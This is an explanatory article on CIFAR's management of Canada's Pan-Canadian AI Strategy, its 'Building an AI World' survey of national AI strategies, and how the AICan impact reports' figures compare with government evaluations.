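# CIFAR's Pan-Canadian AI Strategy team and its AICan reports

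## Who runs the strategy at CIFAR

Canada's federal government launched the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy, its national AI programme, in 2017 with C$125 million and renewed it in 2021 with C$443.8 million. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) runs the part of the strategy that funds research and talent. CIFAR is a Toronto charity, founded in 1982, that funds international groups of researchers. Elissa Strome has led its strategy team since January 2018.

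The team's publications include "Building an AI World", a survey of national AI strategies whose first author was Tim Dutton, and the AICan reports, which describe what the Canadian strategy has achieved. (AICan is also the name of CIFAR's yearly meeting of AI researchers.) CIFAR is therefore reporting on a programme that it only partly runs. The part it runs has changed since 2017 and affects how much of Canada's record in AI CIFAR can reasonably count as its own.

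### Why the government chose CIFAR

By 2017 CIFAR had worked on AI for more than thirty years. *Evolving Canada’s AI strategy with CIFAR’s Elissa Strome*, a 2024 podcast interview from the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, dates CIFAR's first AI research programme to 1983. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, was a member of that programme in 1987, according to CIFAR's impact report for 2024–25. He then created a second programme, Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, and led it from 2004 to 2014.

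That second programme mattered most. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting the connections among many simple units. When Hinton's programme began, few computer scientists expected much of the method. By the time he stepped down, deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, had become the leading approach in AI. The programme continues as Learning in Machines & Brains, which Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta joined in 2015. Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward.

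The government most likely chose CIFAR because it already knew the scientists the government wanted to keep. Keeping them was the pressing problem. In *Looking ahead*, a CIFAR interview from March 2025 (Brooks, 2025), Strome recalled that Canada had a long record in AI when she arrived, but that employers all over the world wanted people with AI skills. CIFAR was probably also useful because, as a national charity, it could fund people at rival universities without being part of any of them. Strome told the Helmholtz Association, which represents German research centres, that Canadian universities were still largely working in silos when she started (*To make a real impact, we need to become more international*).

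Bawagan (2017) listed the original plan's four components in CIFAR's announcement of Strome's appointment. CIFAR would support three new AI institutes, fund research chairs there, set up a programme on AI and society, and run national activities to connect researchers. The institutes are Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto.

### How the money reaches a researcher

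Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) is the federal department in charge of the strategy. It uses contribution agreements, which are funding contracts with conditions, to fund CIFAR and the other organisations that deliver the work. CIFAR and an international scientific committee select the researchers, and CIFAR funds them. Each researcher becomes a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, holds a university post and belongs to one of the three institutes.

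A Chair is more a grant than a job, since the university remains the professor's employer. The award helps the university and the institute pay for the professor and the professor's laboratory. Davidson (2026) writes in *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent* that the funding is long-term and flexible and supports graduate students and postdoctoral fellows. Terms last five years, and CIFAR can renew them.

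In the May 2026 round, CIFAR committed C$24 million to 42 new or renewed Chairs, an average of about C$570,000 each, or C$114,000 a year over a five-year term. That money helps fund a professor's laboratory but does not compete with a salary from a large American company. Strome said people accept because of the quality of life in Canada and the chance to join a network of researchers, as Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Canada’s AI research program names final batch of professors*.

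The institutes are regional, but researchers can belong to one outside their own region. Jeff Clune works at the University of British Columbia but holds his Chair through the Vector Institute, on the other side of the country. Other professors at his university belong to Amii. Chair holders can also start companies. Clune recently co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a startup trying to build AI that improves itself, which investors valued at US$4 billion in its first funding round.

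### Two budgets, and what CIFAR does not control

In the first phase, from 2017 to 2022, CIFAR and the strategy were nearly the same thing. The government awarded the whole C$125 million to CIFAR (Sandusky, 2022, *CIFAR announces plans for second phase of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*). Of that sum, C$86.5 million was for the Chairs.

In the second phase, which runs from 2021 to 2031, the government also wanted companies to use AI and sell products based on it. It gave most of the new tasks to other bodies. The division of tasks below follows ISED's programme guide, *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, and its *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025).

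| Recipient | Money from the 2021 budget | Task |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR | C$208 million over ten years | Chairs, research and training |
| Global Innovation Clusters (five industry-led groups) | C$125 million over five years | Business projects that develop or adopt AI |
| Amii, Mila and the Vector Institute | C$60 million over five years | Helping companies use AI and turn research into products |
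| Digital Research Alliance of Canada | C$40 million over five years | Computing capacity for AI researchers |
| Standards Council of Canada | C$8.6 million over five years | AI standards |

CIFAR's share of the money fell from all of it to a little under half. Its total rose to C$208 million, but over ten years, twice as long as the first phase, so its yearly average fell from C$25 million to C$20.8 million. About C$162 million of the C$208 million is for the Chairs, which leaves roughly C$46 million for everything else CIFAR does under the strategy. In late 2024 the government added C$174 million to the second phase, including C$24 million for the institutes' work with companies. ISED still gives CIFAR's share as C$208 million.

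The institutes now have, in effect, two sources of federal money. CIFAR's funding helps maintain them as centres of research and training. ISED pays for their commercial work under a separate agreement, so CIFAR does not direct that work, even though it happens in the same buildings. CIFAR does not control the computing money either. ISED's evaluators found delays of one to two years in setting up new machines for AI researchers, but that project belonged to the Digital Research Alliance. The evaluators called CIFAR a coordinator for research and talent that "does not manage the entire AI ecosystem".

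CIFAR's own descriptions have not always made this division so clear. Its 2022 announcement of the second phase listed commercialization and computing among the advances that CIFAR and the institutes would implement, though "in collaboration with strategy partners". Its current web page, *The Pan-Canadian AI Strategy*, includes the same computing project in a list of research and training programmes. Most of the list is CIFAR's own work: the Chairs, short-term "catalyst" grants for new lines of research, summer schools, meetings between scientists and policymakers, and teams that build AI tools for particular social problems. A newer item is the research programme of the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (CAISI), which ISED leads and CIFAR administers.

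### Elissa Strome and her staff

Strome came to the post from research administration. She has a doctorate in neuroscience from the University of British Columbia. According to *Dr Elissa Strome* (Henderson, 2017), she was director of strategic initiatives in the University of Toronto's research office, and then executive director of SOSCIP, a consortium for joint research in data science and advanced computing. Alan Bernstein, then CIFAR's president, announced her appointment on 27 November 2017, and she started on 2 January 2018.

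Strome is executive director of the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, one of CIFAR's programmes. News reports sometimes wrongly call her executive director of CIFAR, whose current president is Stephen Toope. She has run the strategy for almost nine years, but she took over an existing design. The government had announced the strategy and its budget in March 2017, and the four components were in place before she began work, so BetaKit was wrong to call her the mastermind behind it.

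She also advises governments. Fulbright Canada's *Dr. Elissa Strome* lists her as a member of the federal AI Advisory Council and the Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group. *Elissa Strome*, a profile from the Toronto innovation centre MaRS, says she co-chairs the council's working group on public awareness. Another biography, also titled *Elissa Strome*, adds the AI expert network of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Health Canada committee on AI in health, and an advisory board at York University. The biographies are undated, so some of these terms may have ended. The Advisory Council post matters most when reading the AICan reports, because the council advises the government that funds CIFAR's work.

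Strome has consistently described the strategy as putting people first. When Brooks asked whether commercialization was not important too, she answered that people are the most valuable part of any AI ecosystem, because new ideas drive the field and ideas come from talented people with freedom and resources. In her account, companies come later, some started by people who attended CIFAR's summer school and others by people who trained under a Chair. This is a reasonable theory of how research turns into an industry, but it also suits an organisation whose task is to fund researchers, and Strome offered it in an interview that CIFAR conducted and published itself.

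In the BetaKit interview, held at a Montreal AI conference, Strome said that CIFAR had "delivered on our objectives" for phase two, which was then in the fourth year of a ten-year budget. For a third phase she wanted continued "deep investments" in research and talent, along with money for gaps elsewhere, and she remarked that a billion dollars could do a lot. The startups on BetaKit's panel there were unhappy with commercialization, government purchasing and investment. BetaKit concluded that Canada was once again behind on regulation, commercialization and capital, and that a third phase would have to account for what the second had failed to deliver or had ignored. It conceded that much of this was far outside CIFAR's remit. The two judgements can both be true, since CIFAR may have met the objectives in its own agreement while the wider strategy fell short of its aims.

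Besides Dutton, the staff who worked on the team's publications included Brent Barron, Gaga Boskovic and Johnny Kung. CIFAR's job advertisement *Director, AI Research* describes a director below Strome who supports her with "intellectual leadership" and strategic management.

### The position in late 2026

Strome still holds the post, though the strategy above her has changed. Be Giant's *An AI expert on Canada’s tech independence*, an interview published on 16 September 2026, introduces her as executive director of the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy.

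The change followed a year of uncertainty about funding. In July 2025 CIFAR and the three institutes asked the federal government for C$434 million, according to documents that Hemmadi (2026) obtained through an access to information request for *AI institutes pushed Ottawa for a $434M renewal of AI strategy*. The largest part was C$186 million to extend the Chairs programme to 2036. They also asked for C$108 million for commercialization, C$75 million for a fund to invest in scientists' companies, and C$65 million for administration and operations. They warned that without new money, Canada would soon have no means of recruiting more AI researchers.

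The government left the request out of its budget that November because ministers had decided to rewrite the national strategy first. By May 2026 CIFAR had allocated the last of its money for Chairs, bringing their number to 143. Strome told Hemmadi that there was no gap, since every current position had funding until at least March 2027. She also said that without the conversation about a new strategy "we would be in trouble".

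Prime Minister Mark Carney announced that strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026. It mainly aims to get Canadians and Canadian companies to use AI, with a target of 60 per cent of businesses by 2034, up from 12 per cent. Research talent is one item under one of its six pillars. In *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), ISED promises to raise the number of Chairs "from 130 to nearly 200". The starting figure is out of date. Counting from 130 gives the roughly 70 extra positions that McLauchlan (2026) reported in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, but counting from the actual 143 gives fewer than 60. The passage on the Chairs gives no budget, so it does not settle whether CIFAR will get the C$186 million it asked for.

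*Canada's new AI strategy sets lofty goals for adoption and growth* (Hemmadi and Osman, 2026) confirms that CIFAR continues to manage the Chairs. The other funding mostly follows the pattern of the second phase. The institutes receive C$130 million for commercialization, including support for founders who build companies on research ideas. CAISI receives C$50 million, some of which may go to the research programme that CIFAR administers.

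Toope welcomed the plan the same day in CIFAR's *Statement on Canada’s National AI Strategy* (2026). He singled out the growth of the Chairs programme and asked for "sustained, long-term investment". He also called the announcement an affirmation that research and talent remain the "primary engine" of Canada's technological future, which is a generous reading of a plan that says adoption will drive AI's benefits for Canadians. He did not mention the July 2025 request.

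Toope also described CIFAR as "a core partner" of the strategy, whereas the 2017 wording was that CIFAR "is implementing" it. *Federal government announces support for AI priorities* (Rutka, April 2024), on CIFAR's website, stated that CIFAR coordinated the strategy and the institutes delivered it. Toope's newer phrase is more modest and fits the division of money better. CIFAR has continued to appoint Chairs. In November 2026 it named six new Chairs and renewed a seventh, and McGill University's *Two McGill researchers awarded prestigious Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* presents them as part of "AI for All".

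## The survey of national AI strategies

In June 2018, before he wrote about national AI strategies for CIFAR, Tim Dutton posted a country-by-country guide to them on Politics + AI, a Medium publication he edited. *An Overview of National AI Strategies* (Dutton, 2018) covered 15 countries and regions at first and 26 a month later, and Dutton asked readers to report mistakes and missing countries. By his count, 17 countries and regions had released strategies in 15 months, and no two were alike.

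The guide gave each country a few paragraphs and used no common scale. CIFAR's "Building an AI World" followed in December 2018. It covers much of the same material, but Dutton designed it as a study of documents, with a definition, fixed categories and counts.

### What counted as a strategy

*Building an AI World* (Dutton, 2018) defined an AI strategy as a coordinated set of government policies with the clear aim of getting the greatest benefit from AI, at the lowest cost, for the economy and society. Dutton called "coordinated" the key word. He left out the United States because its government funded AI research and was removing regulatory barriers but had no overall plan to guide policymakers. He left out Russia for the same reason.

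A government excluded from the survey could still be doing a lot on AI. Dutton's Medium guide cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent about US$7.4 billion in 2017 on AI and supporting fields such as cloud computing. That is almost four times the total budget of South Korea's strategy, which was the largest budget in the survey.

A strategy also had to be mainly about AI. This ruled out Brazil's digital strategy and a Czech innovation strategy, in which AI was only one part. Single initiatives, such as Nigeria's plan for a robotics and AI agency, did not count either.

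Dutton did not apply these rules consistently. In June he wrote that Australia did not yet have an AI strategy, only A$29.9 million for AI in its budget. In December he counted that budget item as a funded strategy. He also counted Denmark's digital growth plan, although his guide had said it covered big data and networked devices as well as AI. Both decisions are defensible, but in a survey of 18 strategies they can change the results.

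### From documents to a heat map

Dutton collected strategies up to November 2018. They included white papers, task-force reports, websites and budget announcements, and he acknowledged that he might have missed one. He used only what each strategy contained when the government first announced it. This let him compare old and new strategies on the same basis, but it left out later spending. For example, China's 2017 plan counts as unfunded, although the government had since announced a US$2 billion AI park.

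The next step was to sort each strategy's measures into eight policy areas:

- Scientific research: new centres or programmes, or more public money for AI research.
- AI talent: money to attract, keep and train specialists, including research chairs and graduate degrees.
- Skills and the future of work: science education, digital skills and lifelong learning for students and workers in general.
- Industrialization: help for companies that adopt AI, funding for startups, and support for clusters of AI firms.
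- Ethics: a body to write standards or regulations, or funding for work on AI that people can understand and inspect.
- Data and digital infrastructure: open data, shared platforms, and test environments with relaxed rules.
- AI in government: pilot projects to improve public services and administration.
- Inclusion and social well-being: use of AI for inclusive growth, and diversity among the people who build it.

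Finally, Dutton judged how much funding and attention each area received within a strategy and shaded a grid to match, using the darkest green for the greatest emphasis. CIFAR's web version omits the grid and the other tables. The French PDF, *L'ère de l'IA* (Dutton, Barron and Boskovic), includes them, although its text does not preserve the shading.

Dutton warned readers not to compare the colours between countries, because they show priorities within each country's own strategy. South Korea's strategy had about ninety times the budget of Australia's, so an area that received a tenth of the South Korean money might look pale on the grid but still have about nine times as much as Australia's entire strategy.

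The shading also depends heavily on judgement. Dutton gave no formula for combining funding with attention, and he did not mention anyone else checking how he assigned measures to categories. Half of the strategies had no funding when governments announced them, so their shading must rest on attention alone.

The French edition's appendix, which profiles each strategy, also has some careless errors. It omits Sweden. Japan's entries on ethics and on AI in government repeat Italy's almost word for word, and Singapore's entry on the future of work repeats Mexico's. The Singapore mistake probably did not affect the analysis. Without that entry, Singapore covers the same four areas as Australia, which fits Dutton's finding that those two strategies were alike. It is harder to tell whether the Japanese entries affected the analysis.

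### What governments put first

Nine of the 18 strategies included funding and specific policies. The other nine were guiding documents that set objectives for later policy. Industrialization was the top priority in eight strategies and scientific research in seven. Research was among the top three priorities in 16, and industrialization in 13.

Industrialization's lead is too small to mean much. Dutton classed Australia's strategy as focused on industry, and if he had kept his June view that Australia had no strategy, there would probably have been a tie at seven.

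Only five strategies covered all eight areas. Judging by the profiles, these were the strategies of China, the European Union, Germany, India and the United Kingdom. Seven covered four areas or fewer. Inclusion was the lowest priority overall, and only six of the 17 profiles list any measure for it. The future of work was the second lowest priority.

Ethics appears much more often. Only South Korea and Taiwan have nothing under that heading, but an entry can mean very little. France's promise to make all public algorithms transparent and explainable counts as covering ethics, and so does Finland's plan to hold public consultations for a future report. The profiles record whether a government proposed a council, standards or research funding, but they cannot show whether any of these would change how people build or use AI.

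Dutton grouped the funded strategies into three types by emphasis and treated the guiding documents as a fourth. The table shows his groups with the budgets from the French edition. These budgets cover different periods, so they are not strictly comparable.

| Type | Strategies and announced funding |
|---|---|
| Research and talent | Canada (US$95 million), South Korea (US$1.95 billion) |
| Industrialization | Australia (US$21.6 million), Denmark (US$11.7 million in 2018, then US$19.5 million a year to 2025), Singapore (US$91.5 million), Taiwan (US$1.18 billion) |
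| Comprehensive | European Union (US$1.75 billion a year by the end of 2020), France (US$1.75 billion), United Kingdom (US$1.24 billion, including money from universities and industry) |
| Guiding documents | China, Finland, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Sweden, United Arab Emirates (no funding when announced) |

The scheme mixes two criteria, using content to distinguish the first three types and funding to distinguish the fourth. China, Germany and India covered every policy area but could not count as comprehensive because their documents had no budgets. Germany's classification was out of date almost immediately, because its government published a funded strategy in November 2018, the month the survey closed.

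### Canada's place in the survey

Canada's profile has entries in four of the eight areas. Under research it lists the three new institutes, and under talent the institutes and the CIFAR Chairs. The other two entries are thin. For industry, the institutes would connect companies to academic research. For ethics, CIFAR's AI and Society programme would develop "thought leadership", which does not clearly meet Dutton's definition of the area. Almost all of the plan was about researchers, so "research and talent" is a fair label.

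The British strategy has entries in all eight areas. It was a plan for the whole economy, whereas Canada's was for a scientific field. Like Canada's, it paid for research and talent, through an expanded Alan Turing Institute and new fellowships. It also included science education and retraining, an investment fund for startups, a centre for data ethics, legal clarity on data sharing, a fund for technology in government, and a council to promote diversity in the AI workforce.

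Canada also had policies on data, skills and government use of AI, but they were separate from the strategy, as Dutton had pointed out in his Medium guide. Because the survey describes the scope of one document, a country that divides its AI policy among several programmes will seem to have a narrower policy than one that publishes everything together.

CIFAR was running one of the 18 strategies it surveyed, and the Canadian profile cites CIFAR's website. The French edition's description of CIFAR does not mention this role, although readers could work it out from the profile. The conflict of interest probably did little harm to the results, because Dutton said he was not comparing or evaluating the strategies, and half of Canada's boxes are empty. CIFAR's interest is easier to see in the emphasis on Canada as the first country to have a strategy, since Japan released one in the same month.

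### The second edition

Johnny Kung took over as lead author for the 2020 edition, *Building an AI World*, which covers strategies as of January 2020. Kung (2020) counted 28 published strategies, from 27 countries and the European Union, and another 18 in development. He listed 16 as new since the first edition. Four of these, from Denmark, Finland, Germany and the European Union, replaced documents that Dutton had already counted, so only 12 governments were newcomers.

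They included the United States, which had announced the American AI Initiative in February 2019, and Russia, which followed in October. Kung also moved Australia and Italy back to the list of countries still developing a strategy. In about two years, Australia had gone from having no strategy to having a funded one, and then to still developing one, largely because the criteria had changed.

Kung replaced the shading with a score from 0 to 5 for how specific a strategy was in each area. A strategy scored 4 or 5 if it had specific measures, perhaps with funding, and 2 or 3 if it had broad goals or a plan to work out the details later. It scored 1 if it only acknowledged that an area mattered, and 0 if it left the area out. The scale is the same for every country, so readers can use it to compare how detailed strategies are, but not their spending or quality. A detailed plan may have no funding,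 and Kung found that most of the new strategies had no new money or had it for only a few policies.

He then used a clustering program to group the strategies by how similar their eight scores were. It produced three groups: strategies focused on research and development, those that covered most areas in general terms, and those that covered most areas in detail. Canada fell into the research group, along with Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. Dutton had put those five into three different types. Canada's classification is more robust than most because it was much the same under both methods.

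Newer strategies tended to cover more areas. Kung suggested that in Europe this was partly because the European Union had published a broad plan and urged its members to have similar strategies by mid-2019. Across all 28 strategies, the most specific measures concerned data and digital infrastructure, talent and industry. Research, which was prominent in 2018, was not in the top three, but this does not show that governments had lost interest in it, because Kung measured detail rather than emphasis, as Dutton had. Inclusion came last under both methods, which makes that finding more convincing.

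Like Dutton, Kung declined to evaluate the strategies, and he did not claim that they had caused any country's progress in AI. Both editions measure what governments planned. Kung ended by asking whether governments had followed through, who was checking, and how the strategies had affected recruitment, research and the economy. Answering these questions requires more than reading strategy documents.

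### Later trackers

The eight policy areas stayed in use longer than the counts. The World Bank's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Development in the Post-COVID-19 Era* (2021) based its eight areas on Dutton's work and a European Commission plan. It folded workforce skills into talent, split industrialization into support for startups and support for chosen sectors, added capacity to govern AI, and dropped inclusion as a separate area. The World Bank's reviewers also interviewed experts and recorded which of six tools, such as legal reform or direct funding, a government used in each area. These records are more informative than a single shade of green, but they cover only 11 countries. In Canada, the Information and Communications Technology Council (ICTC) based a diagram of core strategy areas on CIFAR's analysis when it argued for an industrial AI strategy.

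Other lists of national AI strategies soon followed the survey. Stanford University's *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) included one and counted more than 30 countries and regions besides Canada with strategies by December 2020. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) counted 49 countries by the same date. The size of the gap suggests that researchers still disagreed about what a national AI strategy is, the same problem that Dutton had with Australia.

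Faveri and Bhasin have made the closest thing to a modern replacement. They searched for strategies from 205 countries and found that 95 had one by the end of 2025 and another 30 had one in progress. They counted only documents that were strictly about AI and covered the whole country. After removing strategies that were not public or not in English, they coded 74, including updated versions, and copied out the passage that supported each coding decision. Other researchers can therefore check their judgements, which Dutton's shading does not allow.

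Support for research, Canada's priority in 2017, appears in 71 of the 74 strategies, so it no longer distinguishes one strategy from another. Ethical use of AI appears in 68, diversity and inclusion as a principle in fewer than 35, and human rights as a goal in 23. The categories differ from CIFAR's, but the weakness on inclusion that Dutton found in 2018 seems to have persisted.

The main source of current information is the OECD's *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* (2025), an online database that national officials and OECD analysts keep up to date. According to *Introducing GAIIN*, the OECD's announcement of the tool, the database holds more than 1,300 initiatives from over 80 jurisdictions and organisations. It lists initiatives individually, so it can include the separate programmes that CIFAR's method missed. But governments supply many of the entries about themselves, much as CIFAR did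 for Canada.

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) maps national AI strategies by year of adoption. More than half of the strategies adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies, according to *Policy and Governance*, a chapter of the institute's 2026 AI Index. In 2018, most of the strategies Dutton found came from rich countries.

Canada's 2018 label also no longer fits. ISED's "AI for All" strategy has pillars for protecting Canadians, building domestic AI infrastructure and helping Canadian AI companies grow, as well as skills and international partnerships. Dutton would probably have classed it as comprehensive, alongside the British strategy of 2018.

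## What the AICan reports said about Canada's AI sector

The AICan reports give CIFAR's answer, for Canada, to Kung's question about what national AI strategies have achieved. They combine counts of what the strategy paid for, such as Chairs, with national statistics on investment, jobs and talent. The counts are mostly reliable, but the national statistics are harder to use because they seldom show that the strategy caused changes in investment, jobs or talent.

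### The editions

In *Annual Report of the CIFAR Pan-Canadian AI Strategy*, Strome (2019) introduced AICan 2019 as the strategy's first annual report. But CIFAR called *AICan 2020* (2020) an "impact report" and subtitled *AICan* (2023) "The Impact of the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy". It is unclear whether there were editions in 2021 and 2022, so the series may never have been annual. CIFAR also has a web page called AICan, which it has updated since the 2023 report.

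The 2019 report came out in April. That December, CIFAR named 34 more Chairs at a meeting also called AICan 2019, bringing the total to 80, according to CIFAR's *Canada's top international AI talent grows to 80* (2019).

The table gives the main counts from each edition. The 2023 totals are the sums of CIFAR's separate figures for the three institutes.

| Source | Chairs | Trainees or graduates | Industry partnerships |
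|---|---|---|---|
| Strome's introduction to AICan 2019 | 29 named, 46 expected by spring | No count | No count |
| AICan 2020 | 80 | More than 1,200 students and postdoctoral fellows trained at the institutes | No count |
| AICan 2023 | 122 | 254 people supervised by Chairs who finished that year | 295 |

Only the Chairs column shows a trend. The trainee figures are not comparable, despite an apparent drop of four-fifths, because the definition changed. The 2020 figure covers everyone in training at the institutes, while the 2023 figure covers only people who worked under a Chair and finished during a single year.

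CIFAR also used the word "recruit" loosely. In 2020 it wrote that more than half of the 80 Chairs were "new recruits to Canada", counting 44 as recruited and 36 as retained. According to an endnote, the 44 include people who took their first faculty jobs in Canada, so someone who earned a doctorate in Toronto and then became a professor there would count as a recruit. The number who moved to Canada could therefore be well below 44.

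The 2020 report also shows that the institutes' yearly publications rose from 332 to 713 in two years. The institutes were adding researchers at the time, so part of the increase probably came from papers those researchers would have written elsewhere.

### The Accenture assessment

The 2020 report relied on an October 2020 assessment for its economic claims. *Pan-Canadian AI Strategy Impact Assessment Report* (Chowdhury, Hakim and colleagues, 2020) lists Strome as one of eight contributors, and CIFAR shares the copyright with Accenture, a consulting firm. CIFAR's endnote credits the assessment to Accenture, so a reader of AICan 2020 could easily take it for an outside review.

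The assessment covers six domains: commercialization and adoption, research and development, talent, education, social effects, and responsible AI. The team started from German and British reports on national AI policy and adjusted the domains to suit CIFAR's priorities. It then wrote questions for each domain and chose more than 50 indicators to answer them, using public sources and CIFAR's internal data. Chowdhury and colleagues called the result an initial "top-down" evaluation and a "discovery exercise". They mostly gathered figures about Canada as a whole and did not trace the results of particular grants.

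One of the most prominent findings was that foreign direct investment had grown by 50 per cent. AICan 2020 gives this figure on a page about growth in Canada's "AI ecosystem" since the strategy's announcement, next to a count of more than 45 new corporate AI labs. It comes from a Statistics Canada table in which investment did rise by that much, from C$16.5 billion in 2017 to C$24.8 billion in 2019. But the table covers all information and communication technology, and it records book value, which is the total stake that foreign investors hold, rather than what they put in that year. The report gives a price for only one of the lab investments, a $100 million technology centre that Thomson Reuters built in Toronto, which is about 1 per cent of the C$8.3 billion increase.

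Even with a figure for AI alone, measuring the strategy's effect would require an estimate of how much foreign companies would have invested without it. That estimate could be based on the trend before 2017 or on a similar country that had no strategy. Chowdhury and colleagues charted investment back to 2009 but made no such estimate.

The corporate labs are more relevant, since they do AI research. But DeepMind, Google Brain and Facebook all chose Canada in 2017, before CIFAR named its first Chairs in December 2018. The announcement of the strategy in March 2017 may have encouraged them. The assessment also suggests that DeepMind chose Edmonton because of the company's ties to University of Alberta alumni, which predated the strategy. These alumni had helped build AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and then helped open the lab.

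The assessment's figures on startups are mixed. Funding for Canadian AI startups more than doubled, from US$267 million in 2017 to US$633 million in 2019. The number of AI firms doubled between 2014 and 2016, from 179 to 364, but grew by only about a quarter between 2017 and 2019, from 498 to 626. Some of this slowdown may be an artefact, because the business database used for the counts may list new firms late. Still, the figures don't support CIFAR's statement in 2023 that the startup ecosystem had "grown exponentially since 2017".

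CIFAR's venture capital figures are difficult to compare across years because the sources changed. CIFAR reported $658 million for AI startups in 2019 and then, using a Deloitte study, more than $8.6 billion for AI companies in 2022. A thirteenfold rise in three years is hard to believe, and Deloitte probably counted many more companies as AI companies.

### How the counts compare with ISED's

ISED has evaluated CIFAR's work on the strategy twice. Its 2022 evaluation of its funding for CIFAR included the first phase. According to ISED's later report, the main findings were that the strategy had improved national coordination, helped to attract and keep researchers, and supported training. The evaluation of the second phase is more useful here because it covers the same year as AICan 2023.

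That second evaluation is dated January 2025 on its cover, but it covers the period to 31 March 2025 and includes results for the 2024–25 financial year. ISED lists it among its evaluations for 2025–26, a year that began in April 2025. The cover date is probably a mistake for January 2026.

For 2022–23, ISED reports 121 Chairs, 254 graduates and 295 partnerships, and AICan 2023 reports 122 Chairs and the same numbers of graduates and partnerships. This is good evidence that CIFAR gave the public and the government the same numbers. But the agreement doesn't independently confirm the figures, because ISED's evaluators used performance data that CIFAR and the institutes supplied.

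The partnership total depends on which AICan 2023 figure for Mila is used. AICan 2023 lists 145 active partnerships on one page and 115 industrial partners on a later page, possibly because some partners had several projects. ISED's total is consistent with the higher figure.

CIFAR also wrote that the number of industry partnerships had "risen steadily" since 2017. ISED's count fell from 314 to 295 in the year the report covers, then rose to 357 in 2023–24. ISED includes partnerships with non-profits and public bodies, but CIFAR's total appears to include some of these too, since CIFAR describes the Vector Institute's partners as businesses and public institutions.

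The strategy beat many of its targets, but some of them were easy. ISED wanted 250 active partnerships by March 2026, but there had already been 314 in 2021–22. It wanted 550 peer-reviewed publications from the institutes, but CIFAR had already counted 713 publications from them in 2019–20. The target of 135 Chairs by March 2026 was harder, and there were 129 in 2023–24.

### Talent and the world rankings

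The 2023 report said that Canada had 10 per cent of the world's most elite AI researchers, defined as the top 0.5 per cent, second only to the United States. CIFAR took the figure in May 2023 from the Global AI Talent Tracker, produced by MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank.

According to ISED, the 10 per cent figure is from 2019, and by 2022 Canada's share had fallen to 3 per cent and its rank from second to sixth. CIFAR therefore published a four-year-old figure in the present tense without giving its year. The newer data may not have been available when CIFAR looked, but including the year would have let readers see that the figure was old.

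ISED attributes the fall to other countries' pools of AI researchers growing faster than Canada's, which also kept growing. ISED mentions the 0.5 per cent cut-off only for 2019, so the definition may also have changed, and a wider cut-off in 2022 would make the two shares hard to compare. The top 0.5 per cent is also a small group, so a few people can change a country's share noticeably. The safest conclusion is that Canada no longer holds the position that CIFAR described, and that the size of the drop is uncertain.

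In October 2025 the C.D. Howe Institute (2025), a Toronto think tank, still cited the old ranking, which placed Canada second in the world for top-tier AI researchers.

Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy index ranks countries by combining measures of research, economic activity and other aspects of AI. CIFAR wrote in 2023 that Canada was fifth, up from seventh in 2017. ISED's evaluators wrote that Canada had dropped to third and missed its target of second. The two accounts can be reconciled, though they look like another contradiction.

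A presentation by ISED (2024) gives both rankings, fifth in the world and third in the G7. This matches CIFAR's list, which put the United States, China, India and the United Kingdom ahead of Canada, since China and India are not in the G7. The evaluators apparently left out the words "in the G7". They wrote that Canada had "dropped", while CIFAR wrote that it had "climbed". Both can be right, because CIFAR was comparing with 2017 and the evaluators seem to have used a more recent year. The evaluators blamed the decline on slow adoption and commercialization by Canadian industry.

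CIFAR's current *AICan* web page no longer includes the 10 per cent claim. One newer claim is that the Chairs, as a group, rank behind only Google and Stanford for highly cited AI publications. This ranking is more relevant to the strategy than a national one because it covers people CIFAR funds. But it comes from a proprietary analysis by the publisher Elsevier that readers cannot check. Many Chairs were also prominent before CIFAR chose them, so their citations partly reflect good selection.

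### Would the researchers have stayed anyway?

ISED surveyed 120 Chairs, and 72 replied. Forty-two per cent (about 30 people) said their research would not have happened without CIFAR's money. About half said that going without it would have affected the scope, quality or timing of their research. Sixty-one per cent had considered a similar post abroad, including 21 per cent who had also considered one elsewhere in Canada.

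In the survey, 85 per cent of the Chairs said they valued the freedom to recruit researchers and students. Alona Fyshe, a Chair at Amii, explained in the 2020 report that she could hire excellent people as soon as she found them, without having to secure funding first.

Chairs are less reliable on what would have happened without the money. They have an interest in the programme's renewal, and a researcher who lost one grant might have found another. Considering a job abroad also doesn't mean having an offer or accepting it. The 48 Chairs who did not reply may have felt differently, and the survey did not reach people who turned down a Chair or had already left Canada. A better test would follow researchers the institutes nominated but CIFAR's reviewers rejected. If most of them stayed in Canada and did similar work, the programme's effect would look smaller.

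ISED's evaluators acknowledged that it was hard to attribute results to the strategy, because many other federal programmes also support AI. They tried to address this by asking more people about it, but nearly all the people they interviewed have a stake in the strategy, though they know it well. All 38 interviews were with ISED managers, leaders of the organisations that deliver the strategy, Chairs, or members of CIFAR's advisory and programme committees.

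A speaker in a transcript on openparliament.ca, a website that covers Canada's Parliament, went further, saying that 130 researchers were in Canada "thanks to the CIFAR AI chair program". CIFAR's breakdown does not support this, since 36 of the first 80 Chairs were already in the country. Some of those 36 would probably have left without the programme, but surely not all.

### Slow adoption by business

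Citing Deloitte, CIFAR admitted in 2023 that Canadian businesses had been slow to adopt AI compared with those in other countries. Chowdhury and colleagues had already written in 2020 that Canadian executives understood the need to invest in AI but struggled to use it throughout their companies.

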